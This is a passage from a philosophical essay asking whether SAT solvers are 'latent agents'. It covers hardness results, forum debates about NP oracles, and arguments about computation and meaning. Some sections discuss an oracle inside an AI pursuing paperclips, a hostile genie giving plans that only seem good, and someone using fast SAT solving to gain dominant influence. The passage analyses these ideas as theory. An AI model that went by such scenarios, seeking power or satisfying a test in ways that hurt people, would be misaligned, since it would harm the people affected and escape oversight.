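Some formulas are hard for solvers even though the answer is obvious to people. Suppose eleven pigeons have to fit into ten holes, with at most one pigeon per hole. The formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 clauses prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, as the number of holes grows, resolution, a standard method of proof in logic, needs exponentially many steps to show that there is no solution.

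Resolution combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. From "x or y" and "not x, or z", it derives "y or z". Conflict-driven solvers derive their learned clauses this way, so a run that reports that a formula has no solution contains a resolution proof. Without other techniques, a solver's run on the pigeonhole formula can't be shorter than the shortest resolution proof for that formula. A planner fitting eleven crates into ten lockers can run into the same difficulty.

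Because the pigeons are interchangeable, a program can make the formula easy by adding clauses that fix their order. Exploiting symmetry this way doesn't help with every hard formula. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that large random formulas with enough clauses also almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs, and these formulas rarely have useful symmetries.

Small problems can also take a long time to solve. Edelkamp and colleagues asked how long a shortest plan can be if each action has one precondition and one effect. With six facts there are only 64 situations and at most 120 actions, but there are 2¹²⁰ ways to choose which actions are available. Kissat, a leading solver, found a set of actions for which the shortest plan has 39 steps. It then took about two weeks on one processor core to prove that no set requires a longer plan. For seven facts, it found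 a set that requires 50 steps, but Edelkamp and colleagues could not prove that this was the maximum.

Solvers do much better on many practical problems. According to the SAT Competition (2026), they now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago. For the main track in 2026, the competition planned to use 300 to 600 problems and allowed each solver 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Each solver also had to supply proofs that a separate program could check, including when it answered "no solution". The winner, which combined Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma, solved 276 problems.

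This number comes from *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The group's own solver, Mallob, won the 32-core track by solving 300 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. In the 800-core track, where it was the only qualified entrant, Mallob solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds each. There it could use 32 times as much processor time per problem as the winner of the main track, and it solved 25 more problems. Extra hardware speeds up solvers on problems they can already solve, but it lets them solve few new ones.

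### Do good approximate answers make hardness irrelevant?

A common reply is that these results concern exact answers and the worst case, while people usually need neither. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it. But researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's towns and proved that it is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is also NP-hard in standard simplified models, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins.

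Bylander himself accepted methods that solve most but not all cases efficiently, wherever partial or approximate answers will do. He also remarked that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". People plan every day, so planning well enough to get by can't require solving every hard case efficiently. The reply is therefore right that hardness results don't rule out capable planners.

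But it does less for the claim that a universal solver can plan for any goal. An assignment that satisfies almost every clause of a planning formula can still be useless as a plan. In the parcel problem, 133 of the 134 clauses hold if the robot does nothing and a second copy of the parcel appears in B at the last moment. To get a useful approximation, the user has to accept a longer or more expensive plan that still satisfies every clause. That often makes the problem much easier, as it did in the tests where planners could return any plan instead of the shortest.

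Some goals don't allow even this. Someone who wants to open an encrypted file can write the cipher as a formula whose satisfying assignment contains the key. But cipher designers try to ensure that no program can find the key in a reasonable time, and a key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the file.

Specialised programs also produced the successes with towns and proteins. The best programs for planning round trips between towns use techniques for rearranging routes, and AlphaFold 2 was trained on proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured. Neither kind of program could work out how to bring the parcel to room B.

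## Why would anyone call a universal solver a latent agent?

The best argument for calling a universal solver a latent agent is that it could find the description of a task as well as the solution. In the parcel problem, a person had to write that description, 129 clauses about how robots, parcels and rooms work, before a solver could find a plan. A solver that needs a person to do this for every task doesn't seem much like an agent. The argument applies to an NP oracle, because a real solver would run out of time on many of the formulas.

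### Learning and planning as two questions

The user asks the oracle two questions:

- Which model of at most n bits reproduces these observations within K steps of computation?
- Which actions, under that model, bring about outcome A?

A model here is a program that takes a situation as input and computes what happens next. Learning amounts to asking whether some model fits the past observations, and planning amounts to asking whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal according to the model. If the model's size, its running time and the plan's length are limited, both questions are in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed model or plan by running the model.

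Cook's method turns the learning question into a formula. His clauses describe a machine that runs a program on an input. The user leaves the program's n bits as variables and fixes the input and output to match an observation. Each observation gets its own copy of the clauses, but all the copies share the program's n variables, so the oracle has to find one program that fits every observation. To find the smallest such program, the user lowers n until the oracle answers "no".

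Suppose two switches control a staircase light. The light is off when both switches are down and on when only one is up, but nobody has tried both up. The user asks the oracle for the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that matches these three observations. A single OR gate does, so the user predicts that the light will be on when both switches are up. Now the first switch gets stuck in the up position, and the user asks for a plan to turn the light off. The oracle finds no plan, because none exists under the OR model. On most real staircases, moving the second switch up would work, because the light is on only when exactly one switch is up. That rule takes more gates, so the oracle would choose it only after someone had tried both switches up.

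With enough observations, such mistakes become rare. Suppose the observations are independent and come from the same source. A model that is wrong more than 1% of the time then matches 70,000 observations with a probability below 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ models of at most 1,000 bits, so the chance that any such model fits all the data is less than 1 in 10,000. The number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, which is a good reason to look for a small one.

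This guarantee only covers new cases from the same source. A plan can lead to situations that rarely or never came up in the data, like the one with both switches up, and the model may be wrong about them. Even with an oracle, the user has to write the formula. For a run of 1,000 steps, Cook's encoding needs about 500 million clauses just to keep the machine's head in one place at a time. With 10,000 observations, the total is 5 trillion. The growth is polynomial, which is enough for the theoretical argument, but learning would still take a lot of computation.

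### The oracle as a part of an AI

The forum thread *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* contains an early version of this argument. One commenter advised anyone who discovered an NP oracle to be very careful about whom they told. The commenter thought an oracle would make it comparatively easy to build an "unfriendly" AI (the forum's term for an AI whose goals conflict with people's interests) but would help much less with making an AI friendly.

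Another commenter replied that the oracle would only help with precisely defined questions, and that nobody could yet define intelligence rigorously. The first commenter answered that no such definition was needed, because the learning and planning questions were already precise. The second commenter then asked how anyone would specify the outcome, and suspected that the user would have to specify the AI's response to every possible input.

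The two had different designs in mind. The sceptic was thinking of someone who asks an oracle for an AI. The other commenter wanted to build the oracle into the AI, as the component that does its learning and planning. Such a system could work out the laws of physics and human psychology from observations. It could then look for actions that would increase paperclip production, a stock example of a pointless goal. The commenter thought that, with a little more ability to reason about itself, the system could also work out which experiments would improve its models.

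This answers the objection about defining intelligence but only part of the objection about outcomes, because someone still has to write a test for outcome A. In the parcel formula, a person had labelled one variable "parcel in B". The bits of a learned model have no labels, so the oracle may find a program that predicts a factory perfectly without anyone knowing which part of it represents paperclips. The user can state the goal as a sensor reading instead, but then any plan that produces the reading will satisfy it. The commenter also wanted plans that succeed with at least a given probability, and planning under chance lies beyond NP.

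*Asking Precise Questions*, another forum post, examines the same limitation with an imaginary box as clever as a million Einsteins working together for a century on each question. The user gives the box a scoring program, and the box looks for the input with the highest score. The user can't ask it to "analyze the result of this experiment", but can ask for a short program that predicts the data. Similarly, the user can't ask for a program that plays Go well, but can ask for one that beats a particular Go program despite a nine-stone handicap.

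The poster doubted that anyone could get an AI out of the box with a single question, but suspected that with unlimited questions there might be a tipping point at which answers to precise questions help people state further things precisely. That would gradually remove the restriction that the sceptic in the other thread relied on.

One reply to the post discusses a proposal to ask for the shortest program that performs three difficult tasks, one of them settling whether P equals NP. If the program also has to be fast, the shortest solution might just print a stored proof. Even if it did more than that, there would be no reason to expect it to help with a fourth task, and its code would be so obscure that nobody would know which bits to change. The learning question faces the same difficulty. Fitting 70,000 observations of one kind is a demanding test for a program, but three tasks are only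 three observations about how to perform tasks in general.

### If P equalled NP

A fast algorithm for SAT would do what the oracle does. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) complains that even many of his colleagues underestimate its importance. He has heard people claim that a proof of P = NP would matter because airlines could schedule their flights better. He prefers the view of the logician Kurt Gödel, who wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that a machine with a fast enough procedure could completely replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions.

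Gödel's example works like planning with a horizon. The user asks whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, and the oracle finds the proof if there is one. No computable function bounds the length of a statement's shortest proof, so a "no" rules out only proofs of up to n symbols. One commenter in the 3-SAT thread was content with that and had no interest in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis longer than 10,000 pages. Another pointed out that mathematicians also choose new axioms, and didn't know how to use a computer for that.

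Outside mathematics, Aaronson writes, a fast procedure would let people find the smallest circuit that outputs the history of the stock market, the human genome or the complete works of Shakespeare. By studying these circuits, they might get rich, retrace evolution or even produce another Shakespeare play. He reasons that people can generally understand what they can compress, and predict what they can understand. He cites the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that much of what we call intelligence consists of finding short descriptions of sensory data. On that view, a general method for finding them would make us "almost like gods". Aaronson believes this power will always be out of reach.

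One reader of the 3-SAT thread didn't see how a circuit fitted to past data would help. Another replied with the example of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The smallest circuit that outputs a hundred of them would have to use this rule, because storing them all would take more space. But we already know that these numbers follow a simple rule, and the circuit for Shakespeare might be so large and tangled that nobody could learn anything from it. A commenter also noted that if several traders had such computers, the old regularities in the stock market would soon disappear.

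The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made a prediction similar to Aaronson's in a 2009 survey article. He wrote that if P equals NP, learning becomes easy because we can just find the smallest program consistent with the data, and near-perfect vision and translation follow. Phil (2009) quoted the passage in an online discussion group and asked what it meant, since he wasn't aware that finding general algorithms for vision was a problem in NP. Phrased that way, it isn't, because nobody has a quick test for "sees well". But "find the smallest program that labels these million photographs correctly within K steps" is an NP question. To get from that program to vision, we have to assume that future photographs will resemble the million, as the guarantee about small models requires.

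Thirteen years later, in *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2022), Fortnow wrote that machine learning was starting to achieve much of what he had imagined for a world where P equals NP. Cryptography, which a fast SAT algorithm would mostly destroy, was still safe. Training a neural network doesn't find the smallest model that fits the data, but if a good enough model will do, the learning half of the argument doesn't require an oracle. However, the learning then succeeds through a method other than SAT solving. Boaz Barak, another complexity theorist, replied that the P versus NP question would remain important. He asked readers to imagine being able to find a small model that completes text as well as the language model GPT-3, or to prove that none exists.

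Fortnow's post also quotes Aaronson's 2006 remark that, if P equalled NP, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart and everyone who could recognise a good investment strategy would be Warren Buffett. One reader objected that few people can recognise a good investment strategy. An oracle only finds answers that pass a test, so it can't make up for a bad test.

Noah Stephens-Davidowitz takes this further in a comment on another of Aaronson's posts, *The NP genie*. In the post, Aaronson imagines a genie that answers a question only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check. Stephens-Davidowitz considered asking it for a plan to stop climate change that people would expect to work. A plan can sound good to people and still fail, and he suspected that a hostile genie would be "far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia". This supports the commenter who expected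 an oracle to help more with building an AI than with making it friendly. Finding a plan that passes the test would be easy, so most of the remaining work would be writing a test that only good plans pass.

### A person with a fast SAT algorithm

A different LessWrong thread is about what a person could do with such an algorithm. In the post, *The Curve of Capability, or: Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, rwallace argues that each doubling of resources yields about the same gain in capability. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence or power. If rwallace is right, an AI could not easily race ahead of everyone else.

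Paul Christiano, who later became known for his work on AI alignment, thought that a fast algorithm for SAT, such as one that runs in quadratic time, would probably allow a smart human to "go FOOM within a few weeks". The commenter JoshuaZ disagreed, because humans can't easily modify their own minds and did not evolve to use fast SAT solving. Christiano explained that he meant someone with the algorithm could quickly gain a dominant influence on society, not that their brain would change. The important step would be to search for compact programs with some useful property, including programs that would help the person use the algorithm better.

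JoshuaZ saw two obstacles. Many of the most profitable uses would work only while the algorithm remained secret, and general questions about what programs do are undecidable, meaning no program can answer all of them correctly. The secrecy point is fair, because people would stop relying on ordinary encryption once they heard about the algorithm. Undecidability is less of a problem, because it concerns programs with no limit on their running time. "Is there a program of at most n bits that sorts these 1,000 lists within K steps?" is an ordinary NP question.

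Someone who has the algorithm itself, and not just a box that gives its answers, can also ask for a program that correctly sorts every list of 100 numbers below a million. They can test a candidate program by using the algorithm to search for a list that the program sorts incorrectly. Because the algorithm is fast, a formula can describe this test like any other short computation, so the person can ask for a program that passes it. The same method would handle the robot that needs one plan that works for every combination of 20 unknown facts.

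Each further "for every" makes the formula larger, so this doesn't work for an arbitrary number of them. Another commenter, Liron, claimed that if P equalled NP in a practical way, there would effectively be no hard problems left. JoshuaZ replied with the example of Go. Deciding whether a position is winning requires checking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the end of the game.

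Christiano answered that a player wants to beat a particular opponent and doesn't need to know who would win under perfect play. Anyone who could simulate that opponent could quickly check whether a given list of moves wins. He extended this to goals in general, arguing that if someone can simulate the relevant part of the world, they can quickly check whether a list of actions achieves the goal, so finding such a list is in NP. This is the most ambitious form of the planning question. Christiano admitted that the computation would be impractical in the same way as building a computer to simulate the universe. The approach also requires a model of the opponent, which has to come from solving the learning question or from a person.

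They still did not think such an algorithm was likely. JoshuaZ put the chance that P differs from NP at 97%. Christiano offered to pay a million dollars if someone found an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in at most n⁴ time, and said he would probably no longer care about the money in such a world. Even rwallace conceded that a usable proof of P = NP would defeat the post's argument against a sudden leap, though other obstacles might remain. The thread therefore gives some support to the claim that fast SAT solving would be powerful, at least in the opinion of people who disagreed about much else. But in Christiano's scenario, a person who already has goals gains the influence.

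### Three meanings of "latent"

Evidence that a solver contains an agent may be irrelevant to whether a small addition would make the solver part of an agent, or whether the solver tends to become one.

If the solver contains an agent, something inside it must choose outputs for their effects in the world. To test this, we could run the solver twice on the parcel formula with the same settings, sending its output once to the robot and once to a file that nobody reads. If the answers differed, we would need to explain why. Changing the effects of actions in the formula would be a poor test, because any correct solver would then return a different plan.

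The best place to look for evidence of an agent is in formulas with several solutions, where a solver could influence what the robot does without ever giving a wrong answer. The parcel formula, for example, has five solutions with a horizon of 4. If the solver's choices among them depended on consequences that the formula doesn't mention, that would be evidence of an agent. Being able to trace every choice to the solver's rules for picking variables and values would be evidence against one. We can trace the choices of a program with readable code, but not those of an oracle, which we know only by its answers.

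The commenter who wanted to build an oracle into an AI was claiming that a small addition is enough to turn a solver into an agent. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors wrote in 2025 that a predictor which is not an agent can similarly be turned into one by asking it which action to take. Testing the claim requires listing everything in the addition and deciding how to measure its size. Karnofsky's "execute" instruction is one line of code, but the parcel problem also needed a complete formula, sensors, motors and a person who wanted the parcel moved. A working system in which a short program supplied all of this for many different tasks would be good evidence for the claim. It would count against the claim if each new task took months of expert work on the formula.

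Two experiments could help show how much the solver contributes. The first would keep the rest of the system fixed and replace the solver with a slower one or a different kind of planner. If the system could then achieve far less, the solver was supplying much of its ability. The second would keep the solver and replace everything else. If the system then pursued a completely different goal, the goal came from the rest of the system. Both results could hold at once, and people who call the solver a latent agent may be thinking of the first result, and their opponents of the second. The solver's contribution also depends on how many times the system repeats the cycle of solving and acting.

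The claim that solvers tend to become agents is about change over time, so inspecting a solver once can't settle it. The claim needs a process that pushes solvers toward agency. Competition could be one, although the SAT Competition rewards correct answers to fixed formulas within a time limit, and influencing events outside the formula doesn't improve a solver's score. Commercial pressure could be another, since a company may save money by letting a program carry out its plans without waiting for human approval. Christiano's search for programs that make better use of the solver suggests a third, in which each answer helps the user ask a more powerful question.

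If records from the past thirty years showed that people connected better solvers to more machines and checked fewer of the solvers' plans, that would indicate a tendency in how people use solvers. To show a tendency in the solvers themselves, we would need to find that selecting or training them for speed alone made them influence which formulas they receive or what people do with the answers.

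## Does universality imply anything about goals?

People who reject the label "latent agent" point out that computers were general long before solvers were. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can simulate any other Turing machine. Its rules never change. The user writes another machine's description and input on its tape, and the universal machine carries out the steps that machine would have taken. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop's processor is a universal machine too.

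### The processor comparison

The reply based on this comparison has five steps:

1. A processor can run every program, including every agent that someone can write as a program.
2. Nobody concludes from this that a processor fresh from the factory is a dormant agent.
3. So being able to serve any goal that someone supplies doesn't make a device an agent.
4. A solver's universality is an ability of this kind.
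5. So a solver's universality doesn't make it an agent.

Step 2 only describes how people talk, so an opponent could answer that every laptop is a dormant agent. Calling it one would give us no reason to expect one behaviour over another, because the same laptop can run a program for getting the parcel into room B or a program for keeping it out. It would be a dormant agent for both goals, and for every other goal anyone could program.

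The laptop could run both programs at once. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, considers a future computer that runs two complex AI programs simultaneously. If such programs had minds, he would expect two minds, so he suggests ascribing mental properties to a machine together with a particular computation rather than to the machine alone. If we treat goals the same way, each program has its own goals, and the laptop doesn't have contradictory ones.

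In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) explains why a universal machine doesn't already contain every program it could run. He describes a computer as a system with adjustable settings that determine which computation it performs. In a universal Turing machine, the settings are the program symbols on the tape. Until someone writes an agent's program there, nothing in the machine corresponds to the agent's states or to its rules for moving between them.

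Universality doesn't rule out agency either. As Chalmers notes, people can carry out computations by following rules. Given enough paper and time, a person can therefore compute whatever a universal machine can. People are agents, and they would be even if they couldn't do this. The processor comparison removes one reason for calling a solver an agent, but there may be others.

### Opposite goals

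A more direct argument about solvers starts from the fact that every goal clause has an opposite. The last clause of the parcel formula is "parcel in B at time 3". Putting "not" in front of it makes the formula describe the problem of keeping the parcel out of B. In the standard file format for solvers, this change only adds a minus sign.

Without any goal clause, the three-step formula has 22 satisfying assignments, one for each sequence of actions and pauses that the robot can carry out from the start. The original goal clause leaves one of them, and the opposite clause leaves the other 21. The solver uses the same rules for guessing, deducing and learning in both cases.

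This doesn't mean that the solver does equally well in both cases. It will usually find one of 21 assignments sooner than it finds a unique one, and on a larger problem it may find a plan for one goal and run out of time on the opposite goal. This is a difference in ability, and it doesn't show that the solver prefers the easier goal.

A real solver can also have a bias, for example if it always tries "false" before "true". When a formula has several solutions, this might lead the solver to return plans with few actions, which could look like a preference for doing nothing. To test this, the encoder can replace every variable with its opposite, so that the variable for "drop in B at step 3" now stands for "no drop in B at step 3". The new formula has the same solutions as the old one, but with all the values reversed. A solver that still tries "false" first is now biased towards plans with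 many actions. So the bias is towards a value in the file, not towards any situation involving the robot or the parcel.

A taxi driver who takes passengers north or south with equal willingness is still an agent, but the driver also has a goal that stays the same from one passenger to the next, such as earning money, and would turn away a passenger who couldn't pay. The closest thing a solver has to a lasting goal is finding a satisfying assignment. Whether an assignment satisfies a formula doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world afterwards, so this "goal" gives the solver no reason to choose actions for their effects.

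### The same formula for parcels and exams

Another argument is that the formula doesn't specify what its variables stand for. Suppose a depot has to send out 50 parcels on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and 120 pairs of parcels can't travel on the same day, perhaps because one contains food and the other bleach. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for colouring a map of 50 countries with three colours. So does the formula for scheduling 50 school exams in three time slots when 120 pairs of exams share a student. If the same numbered pairs conflict in each case, all three problems produce the same file, because the file contains only numbers. If variable 17 is true, then parcel 6 leaves on Tuesday, exam 6 takes place in the second slot, or country 6 is green, depending on the problem.

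Given the same file and settings, the solver returns the same assignment whether the file comes from the depot, the school or the mapmaker. If its operations amounted to wanting the parcels delivered, they would also amount to wanting the exams scheduled, and no fact about the program would determine which it wanted.

The philosopher John Searle has long defended the general principle behind this argument, that rules for handling symbols don't fix what the symbols mean. His *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) also compares computers with carburettors. Both can be made of many materials, but we define a carburettor by the physical effect it produces, so nobody claims that one could be made of pigeons. We define a computer by its operations on symbols, and cognitive scientists do claim that trained pigeons could carry those out. An agent, as defined earlier, resembles the carburettor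 because it has to act in the world, while a solver resembles the computer. A full account of how a solver handles clauses would leave open whether it had any effect on parcels.

Chalmers disagrees with Searle about whether the right program could be enough for a mind, but agrees that we specify computations by patterns of symbols, not by meanings. He points out that a device can implement a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules, even though that machine may have no interesting interpretation.

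If the renaming argument ignored a system's connections to the world, it would also imply that a courier's thoughts aren't about parcels, since someone could relabel the courier's brain activity so that it described exams. The courier's thoughts are presumably about parcels because the courier sees and handles them, and Chalmers mentions theories that explain meaning through such causes. By the same standard, if someone permanently wired a solver to a delivery robot, the variables in the combined system would be about parcels. But this would depend on the wiring, since connecting the same solver to a school's timetable would make its variables about exams.

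Researchers already use planners for goals that nobody intends to pursue. In an example from Geffner, an observer sees someone move up twice from the middle of a grid and wants to know which of several marked squares the person is heading for. For each square, a program calls a planner twice, to find the shortest route that fits the observed moves and the shortest that doesn't. A square is an unlikely destination if the observed moves make the route to it longer. With ten marked squares, the planner solves 20 problems, and nobody carries out any of the plans. If planning for a goal meant having it, the planner would have all ten goals, most of which are wrong guesses about where the person is going.

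### Recognising a solution and finding one

The best answer to the processor comparison is that it leaves out the search. To get a processor to move the parcel, a programmer must supply a method, such as a list of actions or a program that can work one out. With a solver, the user only needs to supply a way to recognise success. The user can write "parcel in B at time 3" without knowing that the robot should pick up the parcel before moving.

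*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) illustrates this difference with Algorithmica, an imaginary world where P equals NP. A teacher named Grouse wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to present the answer to the class afterwards, so he needs a problem with a short answer that is easy to verify. In Algorithmica, Gauss can automatically turn the method for verifying an answer into a method for finding one, so Grouse can't find a problem that defeats him.

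Programming would change in the same way. Programmers would describe the properties that the output should have instead of writing instructions, and a compiler would pass the description to the fast NP algorithm. Chip designers now use rules of thumb to arrange components, but in Algorithmica they could define what makes a layout optimal and get an optimal one. Impagliazzo remarks that languages such as Prolog already aim at this kind of programming, but that in Algorithmica it would work.

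Defenders of the processor comparison can respond that a SAT solver is a program that runs on a processor. A few lines of code that try every assignment would solve any formula, given enough time. The solver therefore adds nothing to what the processor can compute, but the difference appears when we count the steps. Aaronson argues that the gaps complexity theorists study are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind, and he compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length. Trying all the roughly 10⁴² sequences of actions for a 50-step parcel problem is like reading every possible book.

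The rejoinder is therefore right that much of what makes an agent effective is its ability to find means to its ends, and that a good solver can supply this ability, even for goals the solver's designers never thought of. A processor needs a solver or some other search program to do the same.

How much a solver supplies depends on how often it succeeds. Impagliazzo describes another possible world, Heuristica, where hard NP problems exist but are hard to find. For most purposes this would be as good as Algorithmica, but trouble could arise when each answer leads to the next problem. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. Someone spends a day thinking of the first problem and two days solving it. The second problem comes out of that answer, so it takes three days to reach and another six to solve. The total time triples with each problem, reaching 59,049 days, or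 more than 160 years, after ten problems. In Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem wouldn't depend on how anyone arrived at it.

Nobody knows whether our world is like Heuristica. But the example shows that a solver could be fast on nearly every problem people bring to it and still fail an agent with a long project, in which each plan depends on the results of the last.

### Rocks and walls

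The processor comparison assumes there is a fact about which programs a device is running. Otherwise, we couldn't claim that a new processor isn't running an agent. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam both gave arguments that cast doubt on this assumption.

Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples alternates between two states, A and B. We watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute stages. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can therefore call every condition the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and every condition in the other minutes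 "B". With these names, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for other automata without input, and for longer periods.

Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He said a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs. If this were true, both a solver and a big enough wall would contain an agent, and "latent agent" would again apply to nearly everything.

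Chalmers replies that matching a record of what happened isn't enough, because the rule "from A, go to B" also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a gust of wind had hit the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that Putnam had not named. The automaton may also have rules for states C and D, which never came up during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to these rules. Putnam's rock therefore matches only the sequence of states that the automaton went through in a single run, not the automaton itself.

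Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument. He imagines that the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Such a rock would implement every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

Adding input makes the requirement harder to meet, because the system must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives. Even so, a system with the right outward behaviour qualifies if it has a dial and a complete record of its inputs. A device that always outputs zero would then count as implementing a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way. To avoid this result, Chalmers requires the system to have separate parts that interact, like the squares of a Turing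 machine's tape.

This requirement is demanding because an automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and a physical system has to behave correctly from every one of them. Chalmers calculates that the chance of an arbitrary object doing so is negligible. An object could in principle get around the requirement by storing its whole history in each part. But Chalmers shows that an object with only three parts would have to triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

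Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the conclusion that everything runs every program. His deeper objection was that being a symbol, unlike having mass, isn't a physical property, so a computation depends on someone treating physical states as symbols. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he distinguished this claim, that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, from his older claim that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. The renaming argument relies only on the older claim, which is much less controversial.

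Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's result, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited period. Their dispute over whether a trace could be enough for a mind matters less for agency as defined here, because an agent must be able to choose differently if its actions have different effects. Going through the right states in the right order once doesn't show that a rock can do this.

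The distinction between an automaton and its trace also applies to what a solver produces. A satisfying assignment for the parcel formula records one run of the robot and contains no instructions for what to do if the parcel falls. The solver's steps don't match the robot's choices either, since in the run described earlier the solver first guessed a fact about time 2 and then one about time 1. By Chalmers's standard, finding a record of what an agent would do generally doesn't count as running the agent.

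### The waterfall test

Aaronson instead tests such claims by asking how anyone could use the object to compute something. His example is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. The laws of physics turn each starting state of the water into some later state. We label the starting states with chess positions and each later state with a good move in the corresponding position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays chess. But to write the labels, we have to work out a good move for every position ourselves.

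Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't, with about the same time and memory requirements. If so, the translation into and out of waterfall states performs all the chess computation. The choice of notation can hide computation in the same way. For example, factoring a large number is easy if the number is written as a list of its prime factors.

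Complexity theorists ran into this difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. If they allowed translations that take polynomial time, every problem in P would qualify, because the translating program could solve the original problem itself. One common solution is to limit that program's memory to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists believe that this is too little to solve every problem in P. Aaronson concludes more generally that a claim of equivalence between two computations is empty unless the translation is too weak to solve the problems by itself.

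The translation from planning to SAT passes this test. A program that writes the parcel formula prints the same 43 clauses for every step and changes only the times. It needs to store little more than its place in the list of clauses and the current step number, which takes ten bits for a horizon of 1,000. It never computes the result of a sequence of the robot's actions. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can solve every bounded planning problem, so the translation can't do it alone, and the solver has to do the search.

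The solver deserves less credit when the problem is easy. The three-step parcel problem has only 22 possible sequences, so the program that writes the formula could try them all and include the answer as three extra clauses. The solver also deserves less credit when the encoder supplies part of the solution, with a clause such as "pick up in A at step 1". This is why it mattered that Kautz and Selman had written their most compact encodings by hand.

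A processor does the planning only if the search happens inside it. If a programmer works out the plan and types in three instructions, the processor contributes no more to finding the plan than the waterfall does to finding chess moves. If the programmer types in a search program instead, the processor does find the plan, but it is then running a planner or a solver. So the rejoinder about search is correct, and universality alone doesn't explain what a solver contributes.

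But the goal comes from the formula, not the solver. If we delete the goal clause, the solver may return any of the 22 sequences, including the one in which the robot does nothing for three steps. If we keep the clause and use a different correct solver, the parcel still ends up in B. The model of the world comes from the formula too, since the solver has no other information about parcels.

The reply therefore refutes one version of the "latent agent" claim, that a solver must already contain an agent because it can plan for any goal. Someone who suspects that a particular solver contains an agent needs other evidence. The reply does little to settle whether solvers tend to become agents. Companies have connected processors to more and more automatic machinery, but they did so because it was useful to them, and a universal device can just as well remain in a pocket calculator.

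The reply also does not refute the claim that a small addition would turn a solver into an agent. The addition to a processor would have to include a way to find plans. A solver already has that, so its addition can be smaller. How much smaller depends on how much work it takes to supply the goal and the model of the world.

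## What does the encoding supply, and can machines write it?

The encoder supplies the goal and the model of the world by making five decisions before the solver starts. The table lists these decisions for the parcel problem, and then for the same problem with a vase in the doorway between the two rooms.

| What the encoder decides | Parcel formula | What the vase adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts exist, and which hold at the start | four facts about the robot and the parcel | vase in the doorway; vase broken |
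| Which actions the robot may take | six actions | move the vase aside |
| What the actions require and cause | ten preconditions and ten effects | driving through the doorway breaks a vase that stands in it |
| How long the plan may be | three steps | a fourth step |
| What counts as success | parcel in B | vase not broken |

The original formula has no variable for the vase. Its 134 clauses are the same whether or not a vase stands in the doorway, so the solver returns the same plan in both cases. A better solver would only return that plan sooner. If the vase is there, the robot picks up the parcel, drives into the vase and drops the parcel in B.

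Mentioning the vase in the formula isn't enough to protect it. If the encoder adds just the two new facts and the rule about driving through the doorway, the formula still has exactly one satisfying assignment. It contains the same three actions, and now records that the vase is broken from time 2 onwards. To rule that out, the encoder adds the clause "vase not broken at time 3". Now the formula has no solution, and a longer horizon doesn't help, because the robot can't reach B without going through the doorway. In the real room the robot could move the vase aside first, but the formula doesn't list that action. Adding it allows a plan with four steps, so the encoder has to raise the horizon too.

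Leaving something out of the formula can also amount to a false claim. If a colleague sometimes takes parcels out of room A but the formula has no action for this, the formula implies that the parcel will stay where it is until the robot picks it up, because the frame axioms allow no change without a listed action.

### Many formulas for one problem

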